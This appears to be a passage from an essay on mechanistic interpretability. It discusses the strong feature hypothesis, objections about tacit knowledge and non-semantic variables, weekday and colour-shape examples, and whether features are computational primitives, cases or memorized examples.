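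*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) is more cautious. It provisionally treats a feature as a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition, which the model uses to carry out a task. It then asks what that condition is, since a model might represent causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed in text. The weekday ring could represent the order of days in time or the fact that writers often mention neighbouring days together, and the geometry alone doesn't show which. The paper suggests that philosophy can help separate real obstacles from artifacts of an explanatory scheme.

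Some interpretability researchers reject the *strong feature hypothesis*, the view that everything a network represents corresponds to a direction and that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. On this view, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. The critics accept that many meaningful directions exist, but argue that this doesn't support the hypothesis.

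One of their objections is that the world has no obvious list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" could be a simple concept or a special case of "dog". It is also unclear whether combinations should have their own entries. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary could have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, or nine entries for combinations such as "red circle". A large SAE may learn all nine without representing that colour and shape vary separately.

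The separability test could help here. If all nine combinations are equally common and the network represents colours and shapes in perpendicular subspaces, the mutual information between the two subspaces is 0 bits, and the test recovers colour and shape. But if the data contain only red circles, blue squares and green triangles, the mutual information rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The data would then provide no evidence that the network could represent a red square.

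Another objection is that some features may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats an operation ten times may use a variable to count the repetitions. The counter is essential, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network could have similar variables, which researchers would miss if they looked only for features with a familiar meaning.

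The critics' most general objection, which draws on Dennett's earlier work, is that a system can know something without storing it in any one place. If a network could follow the rule for how a knight moves in chess only by looking up a stored version of it, the network would also need a way to apply that version. If that required another stored rule, applying the second rule would require a third, and so on without end. At some point, the network must simply behave correctly without looking up a rule. The critics call this kind of knowledge *tacit*.

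For example, a table of the 49 answers in weekday arithmetic shows that the week repeats every seven days, because seven days after any day is the same day, but no single entry contains that fact. An irreducibility test couldn't find a feature for it, even a multidimensional one, because the test needs a candidate subspace to examine.

Defenders of features can reply that researchers have found many directions that reliably change a model's behaviour, so at least part of the computation uses explicit representations. They can also ask how we would distinguish a network that isn't made of features from one whose features people can't understand. The critics answer that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but didn't fit the hypothesis. They regard the weekday circle as evidence of this kind against the one-dimensional version.

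We can reconcile the hypothesis with that case by widening the definition of "feature" to include planes. But if its defenders widen the definition for every counterexample, no evidence could ever refute it. Engels and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring irreducibility, which excludes arbitrary combinations of smaller features, though how much it excludes depends on the maps and the threshold.

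### Primitives, cases and memorized examples

A related argument on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, casts doubt on whether features should always be *computational primitives*, the basic variables of the algorithm that a network carries out. Researchers often define features this way, but in practice they tend to look for properties of the input that they can manipulate to change the output. In this argument, features lie on a spectrum. The network's real primitives are at one end, memorized examples are at the other, and *cases*, or groups of inputs that the network treats alike, are in between.

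In the colour-and-shape example, the primitives might be colour and shape, the cases would be the nine combinations, and the memorized examples would be individual pictures. For weekday arithmetic, the primitives might be a day and a rotation, the cases would be the seven starting days, and the memorized examples would be the 49 prompts.

Finding the primitives is difficult even in very small networks. Researchers studied a network trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and first concluded that its MLP multiplies certain sines and cosines. They checked this by trying every possible input, but didn't know how the network did the multiplication. One later hypothesis used the identity

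xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4,

which replaces multiplication with a difference between two squares. For example, if x = 3 and y = 2, the squares give 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Further work concluded that the MLP instead approximates an integral of trigonometric functions. The first account was accurate about what the MLP computed, but it didn't identify the steps.

On this view, the right level of description therefore depends on the purpose. Cases can be enough for checking a model's behaviour, because if we can show that the network treats all inputs within each case alike, we need to test only one input from each. Even memorized examples can be the right units for facts that follow no general rule, such as celebrities' birthdays. Similarly, on this view, a separate feature for each day of the week could be useful for an audit even if the network computes with a single circular variable.

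The main objection is that descriptions at different levels can make different predictions about new inputs. This matters for safety because the inputs that cause harm may not resemble the ones researchers tested. A table of answers for delays of one to seven days doesn't predict the answer to "ten days after Tuesday", while a rotation predicts Friday. Answering "Friday" wouldn't prove that the network uses a rotation, since the network could also add the numbers and then convert the result, as Llama 3.1 8B appears to do with months. But if it failed on every delay longer than seven days, that would be evidence against a general rotation, even if a ring described its activations well.
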